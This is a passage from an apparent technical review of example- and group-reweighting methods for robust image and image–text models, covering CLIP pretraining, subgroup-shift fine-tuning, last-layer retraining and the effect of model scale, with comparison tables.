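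|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | OpenAI ViT-B/32 (63.3) | 43.5 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 53.3 |
| 12 million | ViT-B/16 (76.2) | 43.5 | 47.6 | 50.4 | 52.6 |
| 12 million | ViT-L/14 (81.4) | 43.5 | 46.7 | 47.9 | 49.8 |
| 192 million | OpenAI ViT-B/32 (63.3) | 67.4 | 68.8 | – | – |
| 192 million | ViT-B/16 (76.2) | 67.4 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| 192 million | ViT-L/14 (81.4) | 67.4 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 69.3 |

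With OpenAI's model as the reference, DRRho beat FastCLIP by 6.5 points on the small dataset and 1.5 on the large one. Across 38 image tasks, the average gain on the large dataset was only 0.5 points. This pattern fits the variance argument. But the reference model was trained on 400 million other pairs, so it also added outside information, which would help more when the model being trained has little data. Distillation from the same reference model, without DRRho's weights, did at least as well in most of these comparisons, and adding the weights gained a further 0.1 to 2.2 points.

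Part of the gain also comes from the temperature. FastCLIP learns its temperature, while DRRho-CLIP fixed it at 0.01 in most runs. When both methods learned it on the large dataset, the gain fell from 1.5 to 0.8 points. With a weak reference model that scored 36.3%, DRRho-CLIP scored 37.7% at the fixed temperature, almost six points below FastCLIP, and 46.3% with a learned temperature.

Wei and colleagues also tested JEST, which uses a reference model to choose whole image–caption pairs and is therefore closer to per-example weighting. It selects a fifth of a large batch, favouring pairs on which the new model's loss most exceeds the reference model's. JEST scored about 56% on the large dataset, more than ten points below training without selection. Evans and colleagues introduced JEST in 2024 as a way to speed up training, so this poor result may be due more to Wei and colleagues' set-up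 than to the method itself.

For the scaling study, Wei and colleagues trained models up to ViT-L/14, which has about 430 million parameters including its text encoder, on up to 2.56 billion samples, counting repeats. They fitted a power law to the ImageNet error and report that it falls faster with compute under DRRho-CLIP than under OpenCLIP, a standard open implementation. In the table's runs, however, the reduction in error relative to OpenCLIP was smaller at the larger scale. It was 15% on the small dataset and 6% on the large one, where training used four times as many samples. Repeating the small dataset many times could explain the discrepancy, because the scaling study used at least 144 million pairs. Either way, the fitted curve is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters.

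The largest ViT-B/16 run in the table took 376 GPU-hours, or about two days on eight H100 processors. Wei and colleagues compare this with an estimated 6,356 GPU-hours for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, but that model was trained on much older V100 processors. DRRho-CLIP also used that OpenAI model as its reference, so its lower figure depends on training that OpenAI had already done.

### Full fine-tuning under subgroup shift

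WILDS is a collection of datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. In iWildCam, a model identifies animals in pictures from camera traps at new locations. In FMoW, it classifies land use in satellite images from new regions and years. *Who Needs Labels?* (Gardès, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests DINOv3 ViT-L, a 306-million-parameter image model from Meta, on both datasets. It also uses HPA, a set of microscope images of proteins, and MIMIC, a set of chest X-rays.

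The table shows accuracy on the worst group for FMoW, the area under the ROC curve for MIMIC, and F1, which combines precision and recall, for the other two. Higher is better in every column. A probe is a small classifier trained on the outputs of a frozen model.

| Method | HPA | iWildCam | FMoW | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.6 | 43.4 | 40.5 | 80.7 |
| Group DRO | 52.6 | 26.1 | 46.4 | 80.0 |
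| Frozen model with a probe | 42.2 | 51.4 | 45.0 | 75.9 |
| FINO with a probe | 61.2 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 81.7 |

Group DRO scored 5.9 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on FMoW, but only 1.4 points higher than the frozen model. Much of its benefit may therefore have come from limiting the damage done by fine-tuning, which can also make language models forget old abilities. On iWildCam, it did far worse than both. The groups were 243 camera locations, many with very few pictures, and a larger step size for the group weights cut the score to 9.3. The best step size differed between datasets, so a user would have to tune it for each one.

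Gardès and colleagues' own method, FINO, did best on all four datasets without reweighting. It continues the model's self-supervised training on the new images while teaching it to encode useful metadata, such as the region of a satellite picture, and to ignore misleading metadata. Each step takes about 12% longer than in supervised training.

Fixed weights can also fail in long fine-tuning runs. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) multiplied the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes, which is 5.7 for CelebA. They fine-tuned a ConvNeXt-V2 model until its training loss was about 0.001. Worst-group accuracy first rose and then collapsed, ending no better than without weights, which fits the theory of interpolation. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the few heavily weighted images, and early stopping seems to prevent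 it. Larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy in their experiments, but only with a suitable class-balancing method.

### Retraining only the last layer

Replacing only the network's last layer, which turns its features into a prediction, takes less compute. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) computes the features of a held-out dataset, selects equal numbers of examples from every group, and fits a new last layer to them. The large network needs only one forward pass per image, so weighting or balancing the examples adds negligible compute at any model size.

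Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) avoids DFR's need for group labels by giving more weight to hard examples. Each held-out example gets a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the original model's probability for the correct class. AFR also corrects for class size. Since p lies between 0 and 1, no weight within a class can be more than exp(γ) times another, a limit similar to RGD's. As in FLOW, the weights stay fixed during training.

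Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why these methods work. They first suspected that retraining moves the last layer towards the maximum-margin solution, but the layer was still far from that solution after ten times the usual number of steps. They then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. They conclude that AFR works because its weights indirectly balance the groups.

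AFR's success therefore depends on how well a low probability identifies the minority groups. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, measured something similar on Waterbirds, where backgrounds can be misleading. An ordinary classifier misclassified 78.6% of the worst group, but only 24.1% of all the images it got wrong belonged to that group. Weighting by errors thus increases the weight of most worst-group images but puts most of the extra weight on other images. Their method removes the information about bird type from CLIP's features before looking for errors, so the classifier has to rely on the background. This raised the worst group's share of the errors to 44.3%.

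As with tabular models, robust weights can make a large difference when few parameters are trainable. In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025), ordinary training of a CLIP model's text prompt gave a worst-group accuracy of 54.7% on Waterbirds and 28.9% on CelebA. Group DRO, which used group labels, raised these to 84.4% and 90.6%. Average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.2% on Waterbirds but fell from 95.2% to 91.8% on CelebA. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that AFR, which weights individual examples, reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on Waterbirds with a different CLIP model.

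### Does better pretraining close the gap?

*A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) has the best comparison across model sizes. It covers ordinary probes and DFR, both trained on frozen DINOv2 models with 21 million and 1.1 billion parameters. The table shows worst-group accuracy, except for MetaShift Animals, where it shows worst-class accuracy. Spawrious is a set of artificial dog pictures with misleading backgrounds.

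| Dataset | 21M, probe | 21M, DFR | 1.1B, probe | 1.1B, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7 | 90.4 | 92.8 | 96.4 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 71.7 | 74.9 | 77.7 | 89.9 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 25.0 | 49.9 | 52.4 | 73.9 |
| MetaShift cats and dogs | 56.0 | 54.5 | 76.8 | 74.2 |
| MetaShift Animals | 63.2 | 72.0 | 75.9 | 76.6 |

Better pretraining often shrinks the gap that balancing is meant to close. With the large model, DFR's gain fell from 17.7 to 3.6 points on Waterbirds and from 8.8 to 0.7 on MetaShift Animals, but it grew from 3.2 to 12.2 on the one-to-one version of Spawrious. Averaged over the five datasets, the gain was 10.6 points for the small model and 7.1 for the large one. Switching to the large model raised the ordinary probe's score by 17.4 points on average, more than balancing did at either size.

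The type of pretraining matters as well as the model's size. When Gardès and colleagues replaced DINOv3 with SigLIP2, an image–text model with the same basic architecture, the frozen model's score fell from 45.0 to 30.0 on FMoW and from 51.4 to 11.3 on iWildCam. Both drops are much larger than Group DRO's gain on FMoW.

Larger models don't necessarily ignore the background, so they may still need help. Rammohan and colleagues found that the smallest DINOv3 model placed 76.7% of its last-layer attention inside the box around the bird on Waterbirds, compared with 57.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version. On many-to-many Spawrious, cropping images to the regions that a small model attends to raised the 21-million-parameter model's probe from 25.0% to 58.1%. DFR, which balances the groups, reached 49.9% with the same model and, unlike cropping, requires group labels.
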